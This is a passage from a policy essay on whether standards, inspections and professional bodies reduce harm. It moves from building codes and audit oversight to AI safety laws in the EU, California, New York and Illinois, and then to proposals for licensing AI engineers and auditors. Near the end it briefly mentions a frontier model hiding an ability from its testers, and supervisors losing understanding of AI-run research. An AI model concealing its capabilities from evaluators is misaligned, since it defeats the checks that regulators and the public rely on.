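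In that earlier version, the code added $1.66 per square foot to the cost of a new house, or $3,254 on average. It saved $10,093 in damage over the ten years, about $3.10 for every dollar spent. Projected over 50 years, it saved $2.37 per dollar. The published version gives $6 per dollar and a payback period of about eight years. The ratio depends a lot on what the researchers count and how they project it, but the savings exceed the cost in each version.

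Newer houses also have newer roofs, so it's hard to separate the effect of the code from that of age. Some evidence for the code's effect comes from Florida, which relaxed some coastal building standards before Hurricane Charley in 2004. A 2013 paper that The Journalist's Resource mentions linked this change to greater damage near the coast.

The estimates leave out deaths and injuries, so the full benefit is probably larger, as Czajkowski (2017) points out in *Building for Disaster*. But seven major hurricanes hit Florida in 2004 and 2005 alone (Wharton, 2019), so a quieter decade would have shown smaller savings.

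*Demonstrating the intensive benefit to the local implementation* later examined how much local officials matter, using an insurance industry rating of each community's building code and its enforcement. The statewide code accounted for most of the reduction in losses, again about 72%, and thorough local implementation added a smaller reduction. The rating combines the strength of the local code with how well officials enforce it, so it can't isolate the effect of enforcement.

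### Auditors whom inspectors could not visit

PCAOB inspections began alongside other post-Enron reforms and cover every firm that regularly audits US-listed companies, so American data provide no obvious comparison group of uninspected auditors. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, found one abroad. Foreign companies listed in the United States need auditors who follow PCAOB standards, but some governments, including China's, refused to let PCAOB inspectors in.

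Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might go out of business, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, than auditors it could not inspect. Their clients also showed fewer signs of managers manipulating profits. The two groups had looked similar before inspections began, which makes it less likely that differences between their countries explain the results. The result held whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

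All three measures are indirect, and one is doubtful. Aobdia's *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality* compares common measures with the flaws PCAOB inspectors found in individual audits. Several measures were consistent with the inspectors' findings, but audits that included a warning about the client's survival were more likely to be flawed. Some auditors may use the warning as a disclaimer.

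Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017, *Journal of Accounting and Economics*) found a similar benefit among companies in 55 countries. The companies had no US listing, so the PCAOB had no authority over their audits, but those audits improved after the PCAOB first inspected the firm that did them.

In the United States, DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that auditors that inspectors had criticised more often went on to fail more clients' financial controls, and that these failing opinions were justified. Audit fees also rose. In the published version, DeFond and Lennox acknowledge that audits aren't chosen for inspection at random, so fixing the flaws inspectors find may not improve a firm's other work. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, compared companies that inspections reached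 at different times. Share prices reacted more strongly to earnings surprises after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. None of these studies measures how much money investors lost to fraud.

Inspectors' findings may not be a reliable measure of whether audits are getting better. At the four largest firms, the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 5% between 2023 and 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the four firms' latest improvement at 1 in 14,000.

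The firms may have improved, but the latest reports also came out after the SEC's changes to the PCAOB's board and budget. The article suggests that the regulator has become more lenient, but acknowledges that any explanation is speculative because the process is confidential. Deficiency rates can't show which explanation is right, since they fall both when auditors work harder and when inspectors are less strict.

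### The missing evidence on actuaries

No comparable study seems to exist for actuarial standards. The closest work reviews what actuaries had said about insurers that later failed. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Property/Casualty Insurance Company Insolvencies* (2010) examined 36 property and liability insurers that became insolvent between 2005 and 2009. Its committee found 89 actuarial opinions from the five years before each failure. In all but one, the actuary called the reserves reasonable. In 43, the actuary warned that losses might be materially higher than expected, but in 33 the actuary said there was no such risk.

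These results look bad for the profession, which deserves some credit for publishing them, but they lack a fair comparison group. The committee also reviewed the 30 insurers whose reserves had fallen short by the largest amounts in 2002, most of which survived, and found the same kind of warning in 12 of their 30 opinions from the year before. But it had chosen these insurers because their reserves proved too low, and most were very large or belonged to very large companies, while many of the failed insurers were small. The report can't show how many insurers avoided failure because an actuary made them raise their reserves. Many of the failed insurers were also badly managed in ways that an opinion on reserves might not cover.

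Researchers should be able to test whether requiring actuarial opinions reduces financial trouble among insurers by comparing those in states that required the opinions early with those in states that required them later. PropertyCasualty360's *Best Study Finds Insurers' Insolvency Causes* (2004) reported that 871 property and casualty insurers had got into financial trouble over 34 years. Where the cause was known, inadequate reserves or prices were to blame in 37% of cases. Life insurance would be harder to study because mistakes, such as those about care in old age, can take decades to show up.

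### Standards, compulsion and inspection

A law that adopts a standard usually sets a rule, requires people to follow it and introduces inspections at the same time. The studies differ in how well they can separate the effects of these changes.

| Comparison | What differed | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Boilers before and after state laws | The standard, the legal duty and often inspection | All three, plus better materials and insurers' checks |
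| Steamboats before and after 1852 | Set tests, required equipment and government-paid inspectors | The tests and the inspectors' independence |
| Florida homes by date of construction | Mainly the content of the code | The code and the age of the house |
| Foreign auditors with and without PCAOB access | The prospect of inspection | Inspection and any remaining differences between countries |

The Florida study is the best evidence that a stricter standard can reduce harm, because builders of both older and newer homes had to follow building codes and pass inspections. Lamoreaux's study is the best evidence for inspection, because both groups of auditors had to follow the same standards. None of the studies isolates the effect of legal compulsion. South Carolina might have shown what a well-known code achieves where no law requires it, but nobody kept good enough records. The 1838 steamboat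 law suggests that compulsory inspection does little when inspectors have no set tests and depend on the boat owners for their pay.

### When outcomes can test a standard

Researchers could study steamboats and houses because failures were common enough to count. The Florida data contain almost 600,000 claims. The results also came within a few years, soon enough to change the rules. Investigators could usually trace the damage to something the rules covered, such as a roof or a boiler plate. Audits are a weaker case, but inspectors examine hundreds a year and can compare the auditor's work with the standard. Benzene is harder to study, because leukaemia can appear many years after exposure and doctors usually can't tell what caused a particular case.

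It is hard to judge from accident records whether a standard against rare catastrophes works. Suppose a country has 100 nuclear reactors and a standard meant to keep the chance of a major accident below 1 in 10,000 per reactor each year. After ten years it has 1,000 reactor-years of experience. If the standard just meets its target, the chance of no accident in that time is about 90%. If the real risk is ten times higher, the chance is still about 37%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the standard meets its target. To be 95% confident that it does, the country would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. That would take 300 years with 100 reactors, and engineers would have replaced the reactors long before then.

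An accident would be stronger evidence, but it would come only after people had been harmed. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because even a standard that met its target would have about a 10% chance of at least one accident in the ten years.

The same problem affects part of the Florida evidence. The state adopted its code because of Hurricane Andrew, but none of the 18 storms in the study was like it. The study shows that the code works in the storms Florida often gets, but engineers have to infer how it would perform in the worst ones.

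Engineers estimate the risk of rare disasters by testing individual parts and calculating how often they would fail together. If each of two backup generators fails to start one time in 100, both will fail one time in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. But if a flood disables both in one of every 1,000 attempts to start them, they will fail together at least ten times as often. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami disabled nearly all of the plant's backup generators at once, a risk that testing each generator separately would not have revealed.

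Regulators can also count near misses and violations, which are much more common than disasters. These counts depend on how hard inspectors look, as the PCAOB's figures show, and a plant can reduce its minor violations without becoming less likely to have the accident the standard is meant to prevent. So a regulator that defers to experts on the risk of a rare catastrophe has to judge their reasoning directly, which requires staff who can find mistakes in it.

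## Who defines state-of-the-art AI safety under current law?

The European Union and several American states now regulate advanced AI, although their legislators had far less experience to draw on than the engineers who wrote the boiler code. None of the main laws sets a maximum probability of disaster the way Solvency II does for insurers. Each contains a phrase that refers to knowledge outside the statute, and someone other than the legislators has to decide what the phrase requires.

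| Law | Phrase that points outside the statute | Who fills it in |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | "generally acknowledged state of the art" | A European standards committee, and each company until the committee finishes |
| EU AI Act, the most capable general-purpose models | "reflecting the state of the art" | Developers, guided by a code that outside experts drafted |
| California's SB 53 | "industry-consensus best practices" | Each developer |
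| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Each developer |
| Illinois's SB 315 | "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | The auditor the developer hires |
| Texas's HB 149 | A federal framework, or another recognised one | The framework's authors, and the company that picks it |
| California's AB 1405 | "widely recognized industry standards" | The auditor |

### The EU AI Act

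The AI Act classes some uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, as "high-risk". Under Article 8, high-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements, taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". This wording mixes two of the tests from the Kalkar case, because "generally acknowledged" brings "state of the art" closer to the weaker test of accepted rules.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires that, once a company has reduced the dangers of a high-risk system, the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act doesn't specify who makes that judgment or what level of risk is acceptable. In practice the company decides first, and an authority may disagree later.

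The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". No European standard for this existed when the rules took effect in August 2025, and the Act provides for a code of practice until one does.

### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting and chose 13 outside experts, many of them academics, to lead it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, was among them. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments took part. Developers also had separate workshops with the experts, which some campaigners called privileged access. The final text came out in July 2025.

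The Code's chapter on safety defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology that "goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of these models accept as the best available, so a developer that merely matches its competitors could fall short, much as the tug owners did in *T.J. Hooper*. This definition of the state of the art is stricter than Article 8's wording and comes close to the Kalkar court's "state of science and technology". A practical weakness is that much of the relevant research takes place inside the companies that must follow the Code, and they choose what to publish.

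The experts defined how well a developer must measure its model's risks, but left the developer to decide how much risk to tolerate. Under the Code, each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, explains them and allows a margin of safety. If the risks fail those criteria, the developer must not go ahead until it has reduced them. The AI Office can challenge the level of risk a developer accepts, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act.

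Signing the Code is voluntary and does not create a presumption of conformity, but developers can use the Code to demonstrate compliance until a European standard replaces it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

### The committee that missed its deadline

For high-risk systems, the Commission followed the usual European practice and in 2023 asked two of the three recognised standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards. National standards bodies send delegates to the organisations' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, and vote on its drafts. The committee's standards will carry a presumption of conformity once the Commission lists them.

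In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies, while fewer than one in ten came from civil society. These are shares of members, not votes, and an engineer from Microsoft doesn't necessarily argue for Microsoft's interests. But the imbalance matters more than it would for pipe fittings, because the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and a software engineer has no special authority on how much discrimination a hiring tool may produce.

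JTC 21 missed its April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, including letting small groups of experts finish late drafts and skipping a final vote on some standards. The first major draft, on how companies should manage the quality of their AI systems, went out for public comment that month. At that point the two organisations hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, after the high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026.

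Legislators instead passed an amendment postponing the high-risk duties (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, a delay of 16 months, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, such as machinery, a delay of 12 months.

The delay was defensible because, without standards, companies would have had to work out for themselves what Articles 8 and 9 require. But the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when standards are late, and the Commission did not use that power to keep to the original date. People whose job applications go through such software will wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection because a mostly private committee was slow. The Commission first proposed tying the start of the duties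 to the availability of standards, with the two dates as the latest possible start. The final amendment fixed the dates, so further delay in JTC 21 will not postpone the duties again unless legislators vote for it.

### Best practices in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a framework describing how it approaches several subjects, the first of which is "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

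SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach to best practices, but not to follow them. The developer could adopt few of them and explain why, much as an actuary may depart from a professional standard and disclose it. The developer must then keep to its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. The law therefore makes a company's promises binding but doesn't specify how demanding they must be.

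Nobody has the job of deciding what the industry's consensus is. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and the largest of them fund the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes reports on their common practices. If all these companies neglect the same precaution, there is no consensus in its favour. A state department will recommend changes to SB 53's definitions to keep the law up to date with the technology, but it has no role in identifying best practices.

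An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to assess whether they were following their own safety protocols. Legislators removed the requirement before passing the bill, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis of a later bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. At least three other California AI bills lost similar clauses.

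New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators amended it in 2026 to bring it close to SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027. The amended text also relies on developers to describe how they use standards and best practices. New York is setting up an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers and report on them each year, so the state may at least have staff who can compare companies' practices.

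### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois's SB 315 largely copies California's law but adds a requirement that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. In July 2026, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described it as awaiting the governor's signature. An August analysis in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a collection of documents on that California bill, lists it as enacted.

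Illinois requires AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". To American accountants, "generally accepted auditing standards" means their professional association's rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules explain how to check whether a company received the money it reported, but they are little help in deciding whether it has properly tested a model for dangerous abilities. AI has no comparable set of generally accepted standards, so each auditor will have to choose a method and defend it.

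The auditor must have access to everything reasonably needed for the audit. The auditor must then report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material departures and assess the company's internal controls. State officials can read the full report, and the public gets a summary.

Suppose a developer says in its framework that it will delay any model that succeeds in more than 20% of attempts at a dangerous task. The auditor can check that the tests took place and that the model scored 12%. But the law gives the auditor no standard for judging whether 20% is a sensible limit. An honest auditor could therefore find that a company complies fully even if it tolerates far more risk than its competitors.

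### NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as legal yardsticks

Some states name particular documents, usually NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Both were voluntary when they were published in 2023.

Texas's HB 149, in force since January 2026, bans certain harmful uses of AI. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's guidance on generative AI or with another recognised framework. A 2025 Montana law requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to have a risk policy that takes account of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something similar. Colorado's 2024 AI law would also have given companies a defence based partly on these two documents, but legislators postponed it and then replaced it before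 it took effect.

Texas law refers to the latest version of NIST's framework, so the state avoids the outdated standards that trouble federal agencies but gives up control over revisions. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. Instructions like this let federal officials change the terms of a defence in Texas without a vote there.

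Neither document sets an acceptable level of risk, which is a bigger problem. NIST's framework explains how to identify, measure and manage risks, but states that it "does not prescribe risk tolerance". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that ISO/IEC 42001 audits check whether management processes exist, but not whether staff understand what they are building. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates covering the development of their models.

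A certificate still has some value because a company with no process for recording failures is unlikely to learn from them. But two lenders could hold the same certificate while one tolerates ten times as many wrongful loan refusals as the other. The Commission's researchers concluded in 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 would not meet the needs of the AI Act, because it focuses on risks to an organisation's goals rather than to people's health, safety and rights. This is partly why JTC 21 had to write a separate standard on quality management.

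### SB 813 begins with private certifiers

California's legislators spent 18 months on Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, which would have gone much further than any of these laws in letting private experts define safe AI. The bill changed so much that its versions differ on who should set that definition.

The first version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, gave the job of defining state-of-the-art AI safety to private certifiers. The state's attorney general would have had to approve at least one certifier, after deciding whether its plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the attorney general could not have modified a certifier's plan, and each certifier would have audited its own independence from the industry.

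Certification would have been a complete defence in an injury lawsuit unless the harm was intentional. The committee's analyst imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and keeps the cars on the road. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered damages from the company or the software's developer. The analyst also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, as the credit rating agencies had done before 2008.

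The bill's sponsor, Fathom, told the committee that only a handful of bodies, itself included, were likely to qualify as certifiers. This gave opponents another reason to distrust the bill, though it doesn't make the idea wrong. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that no special defence was necessary because, if a certifier wrote good standards, a developer could already show a court that it had followed them. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that the criteria were vague and feared that certifiers would exclude industry's views.

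McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. Under the 1 May 2025 version of the bill, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified product had exercised reasonable care (Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025)). An injured person could have overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. As in the waterworks example, such a weak presumption would probably have changed few verdicts.

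By January 2026 the bill no longer included the presumption either. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version in which a new state commission would approve the private bodies, now called independent verification organisations (IVOs), and the IVOs would certify AI models. Fathom compared IVOs to FASB. The comparison is loose because FASB only writes rules, whereas an IVO would also have decided whether its clients met them. The Senate passed the bill by 31 votes to 7.

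### The commission that would have written the standards

In June 2026 McNerney's bill moved the writing of standards from private bodies to a public one. The California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission would have had seven members:

- one person from an AI business with more than 100 workers, and one from a smaller AI business
- an academic who studies AI safety
- one representative of civil society and one of workers
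- the president of the state's accountancy board
- the attorney general

The last two could have sent someone in their place. The commission would have published minimum standards, for checking whether an AI system met state law, and advanced standards, for systems that went well beyond it. To write the advanced standards, it would have needed criteria for judging whether a system had reached "a level of risk that is appropriate" to its purpose, the people it affected, and the likelihood and severity of harm. This was the closest California came to having a public body decide openly how much AI risk is acceptable, though audits would have been voluntary.

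The accountancy board's president was on the list because accountants know how to license and discipline auditors, although the job requires no knowledge of AI. In July an Assembly committee replaced the president with a practising accountant with experience auditing AI and other technology. It also moved two of the appointments from the governor to the legislature, one to each house. Encode, an AI safety group, had asked for this so that no branch of government would have undue influence.

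The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to write standards for medicine, banking, transport and every other field that uses AI. FASB is the same size, but it has a large staff and covers only financial reporting. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested adding staff or having working groups draft each standard. The Chamber also asked whether the standards would go through the state's normal rulemaking process, with public comment and court review. This was a fair question, because courts and customers might have treated the standards as binding even though the bill called them voluntary.

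The commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, according to an August analysis in CalMatters. It would have belonged to an agency that had opened only on 1 July. The state's technology department warned that the commission's advice might conflict with its own work under SB 53. TechNet, an industry group, preferred international standards and noted that Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing similar but separate schemes.

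Amendments on 24 August removed both the commission and the state-written standards. The published analyses don't give a single reason, but cost, overlap with SB 53 and industry opposition all weighed in favor of removing them. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, welcomed the change the next day but continued to oppose the bill.

### The law that California passed

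California's Assembly approved the final text of SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called it a "landmark law" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The law sets up a voluntary scheme and takes effect in January 2027.

The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs. An applicant must show that it has competent staff and can assess the risks of AI systems. It must also tell the agency which benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency can reject an applicant, but the applicants will define what counts as good testing.

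The agency must also convene working groups to help identify standards, and these must include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors and AI safety experts". Including competitors has some value, since each has a reason to expose a standard that favours another. As with home insulation, this helps less with rules that would cost every company money.

Late changes also weakened the independence test. The 24 August version of the bill barred an IVO from depending financially on the company it assessed. The final law bans operational and management dependence, and requires the agency to consider whether an IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgment. An IVO may charge its client a market rate as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result, but it can still lose its next contract by being strict, a pressure that the researchers in Gujarat had removed.

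In a lawsuit over harm from AI, a company's audit under an "identified" standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts can already treat industry custom this way, as in *T.J. Hooper*, so the clause adds little to ordinary negligence law. The presumption of reasonable care has shrunk to roughly what the Consumer Attorneys said in 2025 that courts could already do.

The clause also has a gap, noticed by the Business Software Alliance, because the law doesn't say who makes the final choice of standards or how. The working groups offer input on identifying standards, and the agency reports their findings to the legislature. A judge may have to decide whether a document in a working group's report counts as an identified standard. The Alliance also expects companies to buy audits for protection in court, which would make the scheme less voluntary. This concern is partly addressed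 in the law, since failing to follow a standard does not create liability by itself.

Anthropic supported the bill, arguing that ordinary auditors check a company's controls, while IVOs would have the expertise to test the models directly and "check the homework" of developers. The law lets IVOs do this, but no developer has to hire one or act on what it finds.

### What registered auditors must do

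Newsom also signed a companion bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405, which covers a wider group of auditors. From January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law without first registering with the Government Operations Agency. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the duties of a registered auditor:

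- publish the standards it uses and the basis for any claims about its accuracy, apart from trade secrets
- give the client a signed report that covers the results, any deficiencies and what the auditor could not examine
- keep its records for ten years
- refuse to audit its own work, or a company in which it has a financial interest
- keep anyone off the audit who worked on the same subject for the client in the past year
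- let its employees report misconduct to the authorities without retaliation

The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register. Professions discipline their members in a similar way, but here the state does it. The register may be little used at first, because as of August 2026 California had not passed a law requiring companies to have their AI independently audited.

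Legislators trimmed this bill as well. An earlier version would have started in 2027 and banned auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to work for the client soon afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

The bill's wording on standards shows that there were few to defer to. In April 2025 the bill required auditors to follow "generally accepted industry best practices", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Industry groups objected that the field had no comprehensive standards for AI audits. The final law requires "widely recognized industry standards", but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Where none are available, auditors must rely on their own methods, which the public can judge only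 from what the auditors disclose.

California's accountancy board warned that the bill would create overlapping oversight and inconsistent audits. Under the final law, licensed accountants automatically meet the independence requirements if they follow their profession's existing rules, which come from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Their reports also automatically meet the law's requirements if they follow those rules and cover the required subjects. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the accountancy board.

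## Does AI safety have a profession that a regulator could rely on?

California will register AI auditors from 2029, but nobody has settled what such an auditor needs to know. Legislators usually turn to professions that already exist. When a state asks for an actuary's opinion or an engineer's seal, it can rely on a profession that trains its members and punishes those who do bad work.

Several groups could be the profession that a regulator relies on. AI engineers build the models. AI safety researchers study how models could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. AI auditors check a company's systems or its claims about them. People move between these jobs and need no licence for any of them.

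### The marks of a profession

The established professions share six features that make them easier for a regulator to rely on. Their members have a common body of knowledge, so two competent people should usually give similar answers to the same question. Training and an entry test keep out people who lack that knowledge. Members follow a code of conduct, and a disciplinary body can punish those who break it. Their duty to the public comes before their employer's wishes. They are also personally liable for bad work, which gives them a reason to refuse an employer who wants the wrong answer.

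| Mark | Accountants | Actuaries | Engineers | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared knowledge | Published accounting and auditing rules | Mathematics of risk, and standards of practice | Mechanics, test data and codes | A fast-growing literature with few settled methods |
| Training and entry test | Degree, experience and a national exam | A series of exams that usually takes years | Degree, about four years' experience and two exams | None required |
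| Code of conduct | Binding | Binding | Binding on licence holders | General codes for computing, and employers' policies |
| Discipline | State boards can revoke a licence | A disciplinary board can recommend expulsion | State boards can revoke a licence | Dismissal, or a damaged reputation |
| Duty above the employer | Auditors must be independent of the client | An appointed actuary's opinion is for the regulator | Public safety comes first | None that anyone enforces |
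| Personal liability | Clients, and sometimes investors, can sue | Clients can sue, and regulators can disqualify | The engineer answers for sealed drawings | Rare, since an injured person would normally sue the company |

The engineers' column covers only the minority with licences. AI safety researchers who join the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, accept a code that puts the public good first. But the worst penalty for breaking it is expulsion from a society nobody has to join, and the code may have little effect on what members do. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 168 students and professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas about software. Those told to consider the ACM's code answered much like the rest.

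California's SB 53 protects safety staff at frontier developers from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger, but it doesn't give them a duty to speak up like the one licensed engineers have.

### The licensing exam for software engineers

Computer scientists once had much the same argument about ordinary software. In 1998 Texas became the first American state to license software engineers, through the board that already licensed civil engineers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) was then working with the Computer Society of IEEE, an engineers' association, to write down the field's core knowledge. ACM's council opposed licensing in 1999, and ACM left the joint project the following year.

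ACM considered licensing premature. It believed that no known set of practices would reliably produce safe software, so a licence would lead the public to expect something its holder couldn't deliver. Candidates would also have had to pass a general engineering exam with questions on subjects such as thermodynamics, which few programmers study or need. David Parnas, a software researcher who had worked on the safety software of a Canadian nuclear plant, disagreed. He thought the field already had a core of basic knowledge, and that many professional programmers had never learned it.

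The national council that writes engineering exams introduced one for software in 2013. By 2018, when the council announced it would drop the exam, only 81 people had taken it over five sittings, in a country with more than a million software developers. The last sitting was in April 2019.

This failure doesn't settle whether ACM was right about the science, because programmers had almost no reason to take the exam. The industrial exemption let companies build software without a licensed engineer, and no equivalent of a building department required an engineer's seal. Actuaries take years of exams because the law reserves certain signatures for qualified people. A voluntary licence with no work reserved for its holders will probably attract few candidates, in AI as elsewhere, however good the exam is.

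### Malpractice without a licence

In *Software as a Profession* (2020), the American law professor Bryan Choi argues that courts could treat software developers as professionals even though they have no licences. He suggests that courts pay too much attention to outward signs of a profession, such as exams. On his account, the law defers to doctors' customs because people can't do without medicine, mistakes can be severe, and nobody can write one rule for what a careful doctor does. Much software fits that description too. A court that treated developers as professionals would ask whether a developer's methods fell within the range that competent developers accept, which is close to the *Bolam* test.

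Choi is more doubtful about AI engineers. As the law professor Chinmayi Sharma reports in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), he questions whether a professional standard suits them, since their field is young and has no consensus on standards. The lack of consensus is a serious problem for any malpractice claim. In the waterworks example, the operator needed experts to testify about what responsible engineers do. If practices vary widely among responsible AI engineers, such testimony could excuse almost anyone.

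Sharma draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. She thinks the field's immaturity is the reason to create a profession, because the profession's institutions would force the field to mature.

### Sharma's case for licensing AI engineers

Under Sharma's plan, only licensed engineers could build commercial AI products. They would complete standardised training, prove their competence, follow the technical and ethical standards of their field, and answer to a tribunal of their peers. Someone who fell below the minimum standard of care could lose their livelihood.

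She argues that the harm starts with engineering decisions, which regulators and courts usually reach too late. Her main example is from 2020, when developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to help hospitals with COVID-19, some within four weeks. Later studies found basic errors in how researchers had trained or tested the tools and concluded that none was ready for patients, but hospitals were already using some of them.

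A licence would also help engineers stand up to their employers. An engineer could refuse an order to build faster if obeying it risked malpractice, and could share information about dangers with colleagues at other companies. Sharma thinks many engineers already want to act responsibly and need a profession to support them. The Citicorp tower repairs give this view some support. William LeMessurier could insist on them partly because the owner and the city took a structural engineer's warning seriously.

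The COVID-19 example is a good argument for licensing people who build medical tools. The errors were basic ones that the field already knew how to avoid, and an exam could have tested for that knowledge. The example is a weaker argument for licensing people who build frontier models, because nobody yet knows how to measure the most worrying dangers there, so examiners would not agree on which answers to mark correct.

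Personal responsibility is also harder to assign. A structural engineer can check every drawing before sealing it, but hundreds of people contribute to a frontier model. Sharma points out that even the developers can't say exactly how a finished system makes its decisions. That supports her view that controls should start before anyone builds the system, but it also means that holding one engineer liable for the system's behavior would be unfair and perhaps useless.

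Licences can also keep people out of a field, and large companies could train their staff and get them licensed more easily than a start-up could. Sharma accepts that professions may behave anticompetitively and recommends ways to limit this. A newer problem is that AI systems now do a growing share of AI research. A licensing board can't threaten a model with the loss of its livelihood, so it would depend on the people who supervise the models, and they may understand less and less of the work.

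### Codes, certificates and a British consortium

Most practical efforts have tried to build a profession of auditors, a more modest aim than licensing everyone who builds AI. In Britain, auditing AI is usually called "assurance", which means evaluating an AI system and telling others how far they can trust it.

For *Going pro?*, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked 15 people in or around AI assurance what would make it a profession. They broadly agreed that assurers should know the technology, the law and how to manage risk, but disagreed about how much of each assurers need to know, how to apply it, and who should certify them. Some wanted technical standards to make the work consistent, while others had found that standards limited what they could look at.

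The report recommends separate certification tracks, because checking lending software requires different knowledge from checking a social network. It also recommends that the industry develop an ethical culture alongside its formal rules. Where regulation is weak, it recommends that standards and training show how assurance serves clients' business priorities as well as accountability. This is realistic, because somebody has to pay for the work, but it is harder to reconcile with a duty to the public. A client whose priority is a quick launch may not want to pay for an unfavorable assessment, as the history of credit ratings shows.

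Groves and colleagues use "third-party" only for reviewers who have no contract with the company they assess, such as those a government appoints. By that definition, the auditors that Illinois requires are second-party, because the developer hires them.

The UK government published a plan for the AI assurance market, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, in September 2025. The government preferred to begin with individual assurers, because the standards for judging firms and their methods were still immature. It promised an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and describe the skills assurers need.

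The UK government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026 with BCS, the chartered institute for British IT workers. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) gives its aims as building trust in AI and growing the economy through responsible adoption. BCS can already expel members for misconduct, so the new profession could build on an existing disciplinary process. But a voluntary code binds only those who sign up to it, and assurers who conclude that a company shouldn't use AI may find it awkward to serve a programme meant to increase its use.

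Certificates for individual auditors have appeared faster. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, introduced one for AI in 2025, open to people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published the same year, sets requirements for the firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. These credentials are useful evidence that someone understands auditing and how companies manage AI, but much weaker evidence that they could discover whether a frontier model is hiding an ability from its testers. An auditor who loses a certificate can also usually carry on working, whereas an actuary who loses the required credential cannot continue as an appointed actuary.

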